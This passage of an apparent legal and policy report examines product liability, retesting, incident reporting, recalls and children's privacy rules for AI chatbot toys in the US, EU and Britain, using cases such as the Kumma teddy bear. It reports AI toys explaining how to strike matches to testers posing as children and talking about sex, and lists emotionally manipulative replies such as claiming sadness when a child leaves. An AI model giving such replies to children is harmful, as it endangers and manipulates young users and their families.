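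In the EU, if the bear reached the market after 9 December 2026, the family can sue the toy maker under the new directive. The maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the bear was safe on the day of sale if the defect comes from software or an update within its control. That includes updates the maker has authorised another company to make, and the toy maker accepted the developer's updates when it accepted the terms.

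The family can also sue the developer as the maker of a defective component. The developer's best defense is that the model was sound and the defect lay in the toy's design. An assistant built for adults is working properly when it explains how to light a match, and the toy maker chose to put it in a bear. This defense is strong if the bear's prompt gave no hint of the user's age, but much weaker if the prompt said the user was five and the new version of the model ignored this when the old version had respected it.

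To settle this, somebody would have to put the child's question to both versions with the same prompt. The toy maker may not have kept the conversation, and the developer may have retired the old version. The directive allows a court to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume the product was defective if the company refuses, but this does not help much if nobody kept the evidence.

The maker might also blame the parents for leaving matches within reach. Under the directive, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. If both companies are liable, the family can collect the whole sum from either. The companies then divide the loss between themselves, and the developer's contract terms may leave a small toy maker with most of it.

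If the toy maker is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer. It can also sue the retailer if the retailer doesn't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. For a bear with no traceable maker, like the one in the BBC's test, this rule could matter more than any of the directive's provisions on AI.

In the United States, the bear is plainly a product, so the family has an easier start than Garcia did. The toy maker would argue that the idea in the bear's reply caused the harm, and the family would answer that a toy for three-year-olds needed a filter and a new test after each update. The family has a good chance here, because the maker chose the audience and agreed to unannounced changes.

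The claim against the developer is harder to make. Selling access to a standard interface that anyone can use looks less like taking part in the toy's design than supplying tailored services, as Google allegedly did. The family would do better to argue that the update itself was defective, or that the developer was negligent in changing the model without warning customers to retest. The developer could reply that it knew nothing about this toy. OpenAI has similarly argued that it could not have known what a user planned before a mass shooting in Florida, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A toy maker's prompt weakens that argument, because a developer that receives the words "you are talking to a five-year-old" thousands of times a day can foresee that a young child will hear the answer.

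Many states also let an injured person sue the retailer, though some protect retailers that did nothing wrong if the manufacturer can pay. Courts have disagreed about whether an online marketplace such as Amazon counts as a seller of other companies' goods.

If the update had instead led the bear to make sexual remarks, and the child had not been burned, the family would have a much weaker claim. In the EU, the family would need a medical diagnosis of psychological harm, and many American states restrict negligence claims for emotional harm without physical injury.

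## After sale: model updates, incident reports and recalls

A company can test a talking toy bear thoroughly, and an update six months later can still change its answers. Product-safety law covers goods that change after certification, requires companies to report dangers, and provides several ways to deal with unsafe products that people already own. Nearly all of these rules assume that a product can change in the factory but not after it is sold.

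### When a new part means a new test

Congress told the CPSC in 2008 to make sure that companies retest children's products periodically and after any "material change". The resulting rule, CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011), applies to products made after 8 February 2013. CPSC's *Material Change Testing*, a guidance page, defines a material change as a change to the design, manufacturing process or source of parts that could affect whether the product meets the applicable requirements. After such a change, the company must send samples to a CPSC-accepted laboratory and, if they pass, issue a new Children's Product Certificate.

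The agency gives the example of a painted wooden toy car. A company that changes its paint supplier has to retest only the paint. If it changes the supplier of the metal axles, it may have to retest the whole car, because a loose axle could become a small part that a child can choke on.

Replacing the foundation model in a toy bear could alter every sentence the bear speaks, but it would usually not count as a material change. A change is material only if it affects compliance with a safety rule, and no American toy rule covers what a toy says. The old certificate would stay valid, and the company would not have to run new tests. An update would require new testing if it happened to affect something the rules do cover. For example, if it also made the bear's voice louder, the bear might exceed the limits for sound-producing toys, and the company would have to test the volume again.

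If ASTM wrote a section on speech and it became mandatory, the material-change rule would cover a new model without amendment. But the duty to retest depends on what "a manufacturer exercising due care knows, or should know" (quoted in PocketLaw's *Material change*), and a toy maker may not know that its supplier has changed the model. Developers commonly offer fixed, dated versions of a model, along with a general name that always points to the newest version. A careful toy maker would choose a dated version and test its successor before switching.

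Toys already in people's homes are a harder problem. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), manufacturers determine which rules apply by examining the design "as received or assembled by the consumer". That makes sense for a wooden car, whose parts stay the same after purchase. But a new model reaches every internet-connected teddy bear at once, including those certified several years earlier, and the rule has no procedure for recertifying a toy that a child already owns.

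### Changed products in Europe

Article 26(4) of the EU's new toy regulation, as Eduverse reproduces it, requires a review of a notified body's certificate for a type of toy "whenever necessary", particularly after a change to the manufacturing process, raw materials or components, and at least every five years. The 2009 directive that still governs toys has the same rule. The wording is broad enough that a notified body could insist on a review after a change of AI model without deciding whether a model on a remote server is a component.

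The rule helps only if the toy has a certificate from a notified body. If a maker left conversation out of the safety assessment and so certified its own bear, the notified body has nothing to review. The five-year limit is also very long for this technology, since ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. A notified body could solve much of this by issuing a certificate for one named model version and prompt, so that any change to either would need its approval.

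EU laws also use the term "substantial modification", but define it differently. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a physical or digital change is substantial if it affects safety and meets three conditions: the original risk assessment did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and consumers did not make it themselves for their own use. Anyone other than the manufacturer who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

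That provision doesn't apply directly to toys, which have their own law, but it helps show how well the idea suits a language model. A toy maker could get around the first condition by writing in its risk assessment that the model will change regularly. Nobody can check the second condition without testing the new model. The third condition matters for Kumma, whose owners could pick another model on a web page. Choosing from the maker's menu should not count as a modification by the owner, since the maker decided which models to offer.

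Toy law has a narrower rule, under which an importer or distributor that modifies a toy in a way that may affect its compliance is treated as its manufacturer. A model developer is normally neither an importer nor a distributor, so the toy maker remains responsible for a change to the model that it may not have noticed.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a change that the first assessment did not plan for, if the change affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This is the most workable of the European tests. A toy maker could describe in advance how it will choose and test each new version, and then update the toy without a new assessment, as long as the toy still met the requirements. But the rule won't apply to toys until August 2028, and then only to those with high-risk AI.

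| Rule | Would an overnight change of model trigger it? |
|---|---|
| US retest after a material change | No, unless the change also affects something the toy standard covers, such as volume |
| EU review of a type certificate | Probably, if the toy has a certificate |
| Substantial modification under the General Product Safety Regulation | Possibly, but the provision doesn't apply directly to toys |
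| Substantial modification under the AI Act | Probably, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance; for high-risk toys from August 2028 |

### What companies must report

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to notify the CPSC when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must report within 24 hours of obtaining that information, though they can normally take up to ten working days to investigate if it is unclear. Penalties for a related series of violations can exceed $17 million.

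The duty to report covers a defect that "could" create a hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. So if talking is part of a toy's operation, the recording of the bear Kumma explaining how to strike a match probably required a report. Feldman appears to read the law as not requiring one, because the danger came from the bear's words. On either reading, the duty doesn't cover sexual talk that poses no risk of physical injury.

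Feldman's reading also weakens the incident data he cited in his Toy Fair speech. A company that accepts his reading has no reason to report a dangerous conversation, so the agency's records will contain few of them. A company that doesn't report takes some risk, though, since a speech doesn't bind a later commission.

The EU has separate duties for accidents and for risks. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer that learns of an accident caused by its product must notify the authorities without undue delay through the Safety Business Gateway, an online system. This duty also applies to toys. An accident means a death or a serious adverse effect on someone's health or safety, including illness and chronic effects. A toy's conversation with a child is therefore not an accident if the child is unharmed, whatever the toy said.

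Toy law fills part of this gap. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a toy breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must immediately inform the national authorities if the toy presents a risk. A company that knows its bear explains to three-year-olds how to use matches should therefore report it, even if no child has been hurt. But the company itself decides whether there is a risk, and that is easier to judge for a sharp edge than for a remark about sex.

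From August 2028, providers of high-risk AI in toys will also have to report serious incidents under the AI Act, normally within 15 days of establishing a link between the incident and the AI system. These include any that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to a person's health. That wording fits a child who burns a hand after following a toy's instructions much better than the American concept of proximate cause does. The definition also includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a toy that secretly recorded a family might qualify even if nobody was injured. It would be harder to apply the definition to an unsuitable conversation.

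European law already handles security flaws in a way that might also be needed for harmful replies from AI products. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report actively exploited security flaws, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also provide security updates for a support period that is usually at least five years. If a stranger exploits a flaw to listen through a toy bear's microphone, the manufacturer must report it even if no child is harmed. The duty doesn't apply when the bear gives dangerous advice without being hacked, because that isn't a security flaw.

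### How an agency would hear about a conversation

A parent who overhears a bad reply can report it without waiting for the company. Americans can use SaferProducts.gov, the CPSC's public database, which accepts reports of a risk of injury as well as actual injuries. EU consumers can use the Safety Gate Portal. Under the new EU toy regulation, each toy will carry a code that opens an online record, called a digital product passport, which must show a link to the portal's reporting section. The record must stay available for ten years, even if the manufacturer goes out of business. This is a cheap and useful reform, but most parents never hear most of what a toy says.

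The CPSC may also find more complaints by itself, because it plans to use AI to look for hazards in social media, online reviews and import records, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Modernizes with AI, Raising New Compliance Risks*. The firm warns that false posts and bots could mislead the system. For talking toys, however, reviews are probably a better source than hospital records, because an angry parent is likely to write down exactly what the toy said. The agency would still need to treat the complaint as a safety matter.

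Incident databases built from news reports have the opposite weakness. They accept cases in which nobody was hurt, but can get the facts wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor with an entry on Kumma, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025). According to its AI-generated summary, the bear, using GPT-4o, gave children instructions for lighting matches. The bear was actually talking to adult researchers, and it gave the step-by-step explanation after they had switched it to Mistral's model, so an engineer relying on the entry would start by fixing the wrong model.

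### Repair, refund or a change on the server

In an ordinary recall, the company offers a repair, a replacement or a refund and tries to ensure that no one uses the dangerous item again. In CPSC's *CHE-US Recalls Magnetic Robot Toys*, families had to send a photograph of the toys in the trash to get a full refund. In CPSC's *Montessori Baby Toy Sets Recalled*, buyers of a pull-string toy that posed a choking hazard had to cut all the silicone strings, write "DESTROYED" on the body and email a photograph to receive $5.40.

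In 2017 the CPSC estimated that consumers had returned, repaired or otherwise dealt with only about 6% of the recalled products they owned. A company that controls a toy's server can do far better because it can change every connected toy overnight without the families' help.

In May 2014 Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms in the United States because a feature that let people silence the alarm with a wave of the hand could delay a real warning. Connected alarms received an update that switched the feature off. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could use the same approach for a talking bear if it accepted that the bear's replies were a hazard within its powers. Parents would also learn from the recall notice what had gone wrong, which they would not if the company quietly changed a prompt.

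| Remedy | Effect on toys already at home | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt, filter or model | Alters every connected toy at once | Outsiders can't see whether it worked, and a later update may undo it |
| Shut off the conversation | Silences the toy | The family is left with a toy that no longer does what they paid for |
| Refund and disposal | Removes the toy, if the family responds | The seller has to exist and be willing to pay |
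| Remove the toy from online shops | None | Another listing may appear |

The Nest alarm still detected smoke after the update, but a talking bear that can no longer talk has lost most of what the buyer paid for. Families faced this kind of loss in December 2024, when the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would stop working because its replies came from remote servers. No safety defect was involved, but a child would probably feel much the same about losing a talking friend to a safety order. Regulators should allow for this when they choose a remedy. With a week's notice, a parent could at least prepare a child for the shut-off, and a few weeks of approved, scripted replies might be kinder than sudden silence.

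EU law normally gives consumers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund in a recall. But the General Product Safety Regulation defines a recall as a measure to get a product back from consumers. A company that changes a toy bear's filter without taking the bear back has not recalled it, so the family has no right to that choice. This is reasonable when the fault is small and the company has fixed it. It is less reasonable when parents have learned that the toy talked to their child about sex and no longer want it in the house, even with a new filter.

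### Kumma's two weeks

FoloToy used two of these remedies in November 2025, when it took its AI toys off sale and then changed the safety rules on its servers. After PIRG published its findings on 13 November, chief executive Larry Wang told CNN that the company had withdrawn the $99 bear and its other AI toys and was conducting an internal safety audit (CP24, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*, 2025). OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025).

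Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market* reports FoloToy's announcement that it had begun restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules" and had put new safety rules on its cloud system. AFP found the bear on sale two weeks after PIRG's report, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). That article describes the bear as recalled, but the steps FoloToy announced were a pause in sales and a change on its servers, neither of which required families who already owned a Kumma to do anything.

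R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore that a week seemed "on the short side" but that the real question was whether the toys performed better. A week is enough time to send many thousands of typed questions to a server, but not to observe how children use the toy. FoloToy's quoted statement does not include the number of test conversations or the failure rate, so nobody outside the company could judge the audit. The best evidence that the changes worked comes from PIRG, which found better answers a few weeks later and again in November 2026.

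OpenAI quickly cut off FoloToy's access, but this could solve only part of the problem, because Kumma's worst advice about matches came from another company's model and FoloToy had several suppliers to choose from. After the bear returned to sale, parents could not easily tell which model it used. Its web portal listed versions of GPT-5.1 as options, but neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, according to Particle's *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*. A rule requiring toy makers to publish the name and version of the model in use would have given parents this information at almost no cost.

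Similar toys remained on sale after the suspension. Futurism found several teddy bears on Amazon advertised as using ChatGPT or another OpenAI model after the company had cut ties with FoloToy. Some of those claims may have been false, since the name helps sell toys. OpenAI could have found out by buying the bears and checking whether their requests reached its servers.

### A British bunny returns

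In Britain, enquiries from Byline Times prompted the first removal. Mortimer reported on 6 November 2026 that Amazon was taking off sale the Luocute plush bunny that had given sexual responses to an adult speaking as a child. The government, Amazon and eBay were investigating.

By the end of the month, the parents' campaign Set@16 was claiming that the bunny had been off sale for only about 48 hours, Mortimer reports. The government told Byline Times that it was "urgently investigating" the toy. Amazon's Christmas catalogue was reprinted without its full page of AI toys. On 20 November campaigners delivered a letter to Downing Street in which 52 members of both houses of Parliament asked the Business Secretary to stop sales of AI chatbot toys until companies could prove them safe.

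British authorities can already act faster under existing law. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a local authority with reasonable grounds to suspect that goods break a safety rule can suspend their sale for up to six months while it investigates. The authority may have to compensate the seller if its suspicion is wrong, so it has reason to be cautious when the suspected breach occurred in a conversation with the product and no accepted test exists.

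Checking a toy's paperwork carries less risk. *Product Safety Report for Pipihome Rainbow Mystery Squishy Bun*, a British government notice about an ordinary squeezable toy, reports that officials rejected a shipment at the border because the declaration of conformity did not match the product. Amazon removed the listing, and nobody had to show that the toy had harmed a child. Officials could start by demanding the declarations and safety assessments for the AI toys that campaigners found on sale in Britain. This would catch careless sellers, but it would not stop a company with correct documents from selling a bear that talked about bondage.

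The notice identifies the squeezable toy partly by its Amazon product codes, but a seller could bring a removed toy back under a new listing. The new listing would get a new code, and buyers would see what looks like a different product. EU authorities can order an online marketplace to remove a dangerous product's listing and any identical ones, and the marketplace has two working days to comply. However, many toy companies put the same electronics in different plush animals, so a search for identical listings would miss a removed toy that returned as a different animal.

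### Germany and My Friend Cayla

Germany took the talking doll My Friend Cayla off the market in 2017 without using toy law. The doll connected by Bluetooth to a phone app, which looked up answers to a child's questions on the internet. The connection had no effective security, so a stranger with a phone near the house could listen through the doll or talk to the child. The Norwegian Consumer Council had publicised these flaws in December 2016.

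On 17 February 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, announced that the Cayla doll was illegal. German law prohibited transmitters that were disguised as everyday objects and could secretly record people. The agency told shops to stop selling the doll and parents to destroy any they owned, but said it did not plan to take action against families. The ban covered owning such a device as well as selling it, so it applied to dolls already in homes, and a software fix would have been legally awkward.

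The agency could act this quickly because it had to establish only what the doll could do, not that anyone had listened to a child. An engineer can demonstrate a hidden microphone in an afternoon. But the same law would not help against a bear that records only while a child holds a button, however harmful its answers.

The comparison also shows a drawback of acting on design alone. The ban based on Cayla's connection covered every doll, including those of families who knew about the microphone and didn't mind. This is easier to defend for a security flaw, because neighbours and visitors hadn't agreed to be recorded. Where the concern is what a toy says, a narrower order that switched off free conversation but left stories and songs might protect children just as well.

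### Shops clear their shelves

American retailers removed far more AI toys from sale in late 2026 than any safety agency is reported to have done. Shortly after PIRG's November report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the products it had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). By 2 December, Amazon was "far along" in removing most toys with AI chatbots, according to the advocacy group Fairplay in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). About a week earlier, more than 150 organisations and experts had written to Amazon and eBay asking them to stop selling such toys.

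The decision targeted a category more than individual toys. Giella reports that the removed brands included GoLabs and Alilo, whose toys had failed PIRG's latest tests, but also Curio and Miko. Miko pointed out that PIRG's 2026 report had rated its platform's safety guardrails the most consistent. A company has less reason to improve its toy if it loses its biggest shop along with companies that don't improve theirs. But a shop with no reliable test for conversation can't easily tell a good toy from one that has avoided problems by luck. Amazon's new approval process could restore the incentive if companies know what they have to show.

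Fairplay's program director, Rachel Franz, said that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". AI companions for adults stayed on sale, so a seller could try to keep a plush bear listed by removing the word "children" from its description. Walmart told Newsweek that it has controls to block AI or internet-connected toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. Franz said that eBay had not followed Amazon as of early December.

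Removing listings is the fastest remedy available because a shop can take down thousands without proving a legal violation. But it doesn't change the toys that families already own. Amazon knows who bought most of them and could send every customer the test results. A safety agency that ordered a recall would normally require such a notice.

### How much the agencies can handle

The CPSC had a record year in 2025, with 542 recalls and safety warnings, according to Feldman. The recalls covered 26 million products, and the agency sent nearly 90,000 takedown notices to third-party sellers. It had only one commissioner for much of that year and most of the next, so a small commission is not in itself an obstacle to enforcement. The 542 total includes warnings, which the agency can issue when a seller won't agree to a recall, so it doesn't measure how many families received a remedy.

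The pace may have slowed since. *Consumer Product Recalls 2026* (Moraru, 2026) counts 371 CPSC notices up to 25 November, or roughly 410 over a full year at the same rate. This count comes from a trade website and may not include exactly the same things as the agency's own, so the difference is only suggestive.

Sending takedown notices would add little to the agency's work, but testing the toys would add much more. Senator Duckworth's office (2026) reported that an Amazon search for "AI toys" returned more than 2,000 results in March 2026. Even if every result were a separate toy, which is very unlikely, one notice for each would have added about 2% to the agency's total for 2025. If only 200 of the results were distinct talking toys, and the agency held 3,000 conversations with each, it would have 600,000 transcripts. At two minutes apiece, reading them would take 20,000 hours, or about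 ten years of one person's work. The agency would have to let an AI judge do most of the reading, or require companies to submit their own results and then check a sample itself.

Many of the sellers are also beyond the agency's reach. Feldman said Chinese goods make up a third of the consumer imports the CPSC oversees but more than three quarters of the safety violations it identifies. He also described wider investigations into the shopping platforms Temu and Shein. Chillife, which sold the choking-hazard toy on Amazon, did respond with its $5.40, but a seller with no American office can ignore the agency, close its account and start again under another name.

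A toy imported into the EU needs a company established there to answer for its compliance documents. Authorities can contact that company, but it may not have the money for refunds or any control over the toy's server. In the US, the CPSC has tried to hold the marketplace responsible. In July 2024 it decided that Amazon was legally a distributor of goods that other companies sold through its warehouses, and it later ordered Amazon to notify and refund buyers of more than 400,000 hazardous items. Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order. Under the CPSC's interpretation, Amazon would have to refund buyers of a dangerous toy even if the seller had vanished, but the agency would first have to accept that it had the power to regulate the danger.

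## Child users: age limits, consent and privacy law

No American agency is known to have recalled a toy because of what it says, but the US government has taken toy makers to court over the data they collect from children. Privacy law, like toy law, protects children only up to a certain age. That age varies between laws, as does the test for whether a product is meant for children.

### Where the age lines fall

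The main American law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The table compares it with other laws that may also apply to a talking toy bear.

| Law | Who counts as a child | Which products it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US testing and certification rules | 12 or under | Products that a company designs or intends mainly for children |
| COPPA | Under 13 | Online services directed to children, or whose operators know that a user is a child |
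| EU and British toy law | Under 14 | Products for children's play, even if adults use them too |
| California's ban on chatbot toys | Under 16 (under 18 in the bill's June 2026 version) | Toys that include a companion chatbot |
| California's SB 1119 | Under 18 | Companion chatbots, whether or not they are in a toy |
| Britain's Children's Code | Under 18 | Online services that children are likely to use |

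The top two rows describe the same children in different words. An American company could sell a talking bear for 13-year-olds without outside laboratory tests or parental consent, but the same bear would still be a toy in Europe. Only the two Californian age limits come from laws about chatbots. The others are based on how children handle objects or when they can decide to give a company information, and neither is a good guide to when a child can safely talk to a chatbot.

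Printing "ages 14 and up" on the box does not by itself exempt a product from these laws. The CPSC considers the maker's stated age only if it is reasonable, and also looks at packaging, advertising and how consumers see the product. The FTC, which enforces COPPA, looks at similar evidence, such as cartoon characters and child-oriented activities. A plush bear that talks like a nursery-school teacher would probably count as a children's product whatever its label.

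### The family tablet

A family tablet is not a children's product under American safety law, no matter how often a seven-year-old uses it, because its maker does not intend it mainly for children. It does not need a Children's Product Certificate, and toy law does not cover the AI assistant in a shopping app on the tablet.

COPPA is also lenient towards products for a general audience, whose operators have duties only if they have actual knowledge that a user is under 13. *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks* (Brandenburg and Vandris, 2026) advises companies to evaluate whether they have such knowledge. The test gives companies some reason not to ask users their age. Chatbots complicate this because children mention their age unprompted. If a child tells a shopping assistant that she is in second grade, it is unsettled whether that gives the company actual knowledge.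 The company would have trouble denying that it knew if the assistant had switched to simpler words in reply.

Companies that serve a general audience can still face large penalties over children's privacy. TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle claims that it illegally collected personal information from children under 13, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*.

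California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which applies from January 2027, will make it harder for developers to claim they don't know a user's age. Parents will enter a child's age when they set up a phone, laptop or tablet, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. The device will then pass one of four age ranges to apps: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Users won't have to upload identity documents, according to EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup*. A developer that receives the signal will be treated as knowing the user's age range.

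The age signal from a phone or tablet gives the account holder's age, even when someone else is using the device. If a child borrows her father's tablet, every app on it receives a signal that she is an adult. Talking toys have the same problem because parents usually set them up through an app on their own phones. A toy maker that relied on the phone's signal would record a three-year-old as an adult, so it should instead rely on the age for which it sells the toy.

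### What COPPA requires of a talking toy

COPPA covers internet-connected toys directed to children under 13. The toy maker must publish a privacy policy, notify parents directly and get verifiable parental consent before it collects a child's personal information. Parents can ask to see the information and have it deleted. The maker must keep the information secure and cannot require a child to disclose more than is reasonably necessary to play.

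Personal information includes a child's name, photograph, precise location and recorded voice. It also includes anything about the child that the company combines with such an identifier. If a toy's server stores the sentence "Daddy shouts at night" under a family's account, the sentence is personal information even though it contains no name.

Consent is verifiable only if the method gives reasonable assurance that the person consenting is the child's parent. A company can use a card payment, a check of an identity document or a video call, among other methods. Buying the bear in a shop isn't enough, partly because the buyer may not be the parent. PIRG's researchers found no privacy policy for Kumma in 2025. If there was none, and the bear was directed to children under 13, FoloToy failed to meet one of COPPA's most basic requirements.

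The FTC allows a company to collect a recording of a child's voice without parental consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond to the child's request, doesn't disclose it and deletes it immediately afterwards. The FTC first announced this exception as an enforcement policy in 2017, with voice searches and commands in mind, and has since written it into the rule.

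A talking bear could fit this exception only if it discarded each recording as soon as it replied and its maker disclosed the practice in its privacy policy. A bear that asks for the child's name or stores transcripts under an account needs consent. Curio keeps transcripts for 90 days, so it cannot rely on the exception for them.

The FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now covers biometric identifiers, limits how long companies can keep children's data, and requires separate parental consent before they disclose it to third parties for advertising and other purposes, according to Reed Smith's *It’s all about the kids*. Two of these changes matter particularly for toys:

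- Miko's policy of keeping biometric data for up to three years needs a good reason, because a company may keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected them.
- A toy maker can send a child's words to a speech service or model developer without separate consent if the toy needs them to work. The FTC has explained that using the words to train AI is not part of providing the toy, so it does need separate consent.

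### Cases against toy makers

In January 2018 VTech, a Hong Kong maker of electronic toys, agreed to pay $650,000 to settle the FTC's first children's privacy case involving connected toys. The FTC alleged that the company collected data on hundreds of thousands of children without proper notice and consent, and did not secure the data. A hacker broke into its systems in 2015.

The Chinese company Apitor sells programmable robots. The US government alleged that its phone app collected children's location without telling parents or getting their consent (Nicholls and Metrey 2025, *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert*). According to the FTC, the app let a third party in China collect the data. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay.

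In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it indefinitely kept children's recordings from Alexa, its general-purpose voice assistant, and did not fully honor parents' requests to delete them. This is the case most similar to one involving a talking toy.

None of these cases concerned what a product said. They do show that the law works fairly well for privacy, and AI toys raise many privacy problems. In January 2026 security researchers found that about 50,000 transcripts of children's chats with Bondu's toys were open to anyone with a Google account. Such records can also outlast the company that made them. In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general asked for protections for children in any sale of the bankrupt company behind Character.AI, which holds private conversations involving children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks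 Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The same problem would arise if a toy maker that held children's transcripts failed.

### A toy that obeys COPPA and still explains matches

The CPSC points to COPPA as an existing framework for toys with chatbots. But a toy bear that runs a small foundation model on an internal chip and never connects to the internet could explain to a four-year-old how to strike a match, and COPPA wouldn't apply to it because it sends no recordings or transcripts to anyone.

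A connected toy bear could comply fully with COPPA and still say something harmful to a child. The law governs the information a company collects from children but does not cover what its toys say to them. A parent who consents to the collection of a child's voice has not checked or agreed to what the bear may say in reply.

COPPA has some indirect effects on speech. The notice it requires may alert parents that the toy connects to an AI service. Limits on stored data may leave the toy with less information to use in persuading a child to keep playing. A parent who asks to see the child's data may discover a disturbing conversation.

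Deleting data promptly also destroys evidence. A toy that fits the voice exception and keeps no transcript protects privacy best but is the hardest to investigate after a complaint. Toy makers could reduce this conflict by storing the toy's replies without the child's words or any account number. Investigators could then search for dangerous replies without reading what the child said, though the company would have to remove any names the toy repeated.

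European regulators have used data-protection law more aggressively. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot app, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited risks to minors, including replies unsuitable for their age, and later fined the company €5 million. The order indirectly stopped the conversations too, because a chatbot has to process users' words to reply. But the authority's legal grounds were failures such as lacking a lawful basis for processing the data and an effective age check, so a company could fix those and resume service without making its replies safer.

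COPPA is a sensible way to regulate who may hold a child's recordings, but it does not replace testing what the toy says.

### The FTC's other powers

The FTC has used its power over unfair practices to protect children. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million after the FTC alleged that the company had let children run up charges in apps without their parents' informed consent. A toy that pressed a child to buy a subscription could raise a similar issue. Lost money is easier to prove than emotional harm, so this approach would do little about sexual conversations between toys and children.

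In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions, according to AM 920 The Answer's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test their chatbots, limit children's use and make money from engagement. The FTC used its power to study industries, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. None of the seven is a toy maker, but at least four develop models that a toy could use.

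In October 2026 the agency confirmed a broader investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes the agency's demands for information. Nothing published so far shows that the investigation covers toys.

On 1 July the FTC also proposed a policy under which AI developers would "likely" deceive consumers if they steered a model's answers towards undisclosed aims that users don't expect. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), a critical opinion piece, argues that the First Amendment protects such steering as editing. It also points out that the proposal doesn't identify any deceived consumer. The policy could affect toys and general-purpose assistants differently. A toy maker has to steer its product away from some accurate answers, such as how to light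 a match, but parents surely expect that, so the maker would face little risk. The developer of a general-purpose assistant would have more reason to disclose that the assistant withholds the same answer from users it guesses are children.

The proposal is a new theory of deception, but Mondaq's *Privacy law recap 2025* reports that the FTC's leaders had been moving from novel theories towards established laws such as COPPA. If they take the same approach to toys, the next FTC case against a toymaker will probably be about data or a false safety claim.

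### California's rules for companion chatbots

California has gone further than the federal government in regulating what chatbots say to children. Its first law on the subject, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

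A talking bear sold as a friend fits this definition well, though the maker of a toy with almost no memory could argue that the toy doesn't sustain a relationship. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, probably including a supermarket's recipe assistant. It also excludes some voice-controlled speakers, unless their output is likely to elicit an emotional response. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT can count as companions, so an assistant on the family tablet may come under this law even though toy law doesn't cover it.

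SB 243 requires every operator to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against some sexual content. An injured person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety. One bars social media companies from offering "addictive" features to users under 16 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Another, SB 1119, replaces SB 243's duties to known minors with a much longer list. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after talking to OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it.

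GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. Operators must either determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. The second option would be easy for a toy maker. By default, a child's session ends after an hour and daily use is limited to two hours. The chatbot doesn't carry memories between conversations, with some allowance for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.

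Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior. The table shows how both laws apply to replies like those testers have recorded from toys.

| What the toy does | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that it will be sad if the child leaves | No specific rule | On the list, as a claim to be capable of emotion |
| Praises the child constantly | No specific rule | On the list, if the praise is out of proportion |
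| Explains sexual practices | Covered only if it shows images or directly tells the child to take part | On the list if the talk is legally obscene, which a mild explanation may not be |
| Explains how to strike a match | No specific rule | Not on the list, but the operator must assess and reduce foreseeable physical risks |

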